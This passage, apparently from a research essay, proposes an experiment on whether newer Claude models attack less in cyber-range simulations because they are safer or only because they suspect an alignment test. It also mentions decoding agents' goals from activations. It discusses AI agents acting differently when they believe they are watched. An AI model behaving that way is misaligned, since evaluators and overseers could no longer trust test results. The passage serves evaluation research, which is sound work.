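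The same experiment could test whether newer Claude models attack less in simulations because they are safer or because they suspect an alignment test, a question that Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave open. If the attack rate stayed low when the suspicion was suppressed, the models would probably be safer, provided that the intervention had not also made them worse at attacking. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on an agent in a cyber range, or to have decoded such an agent's goals from its activations. For most of the models in the 2026 incidents, only the developers could do either, because the parameters are not public.
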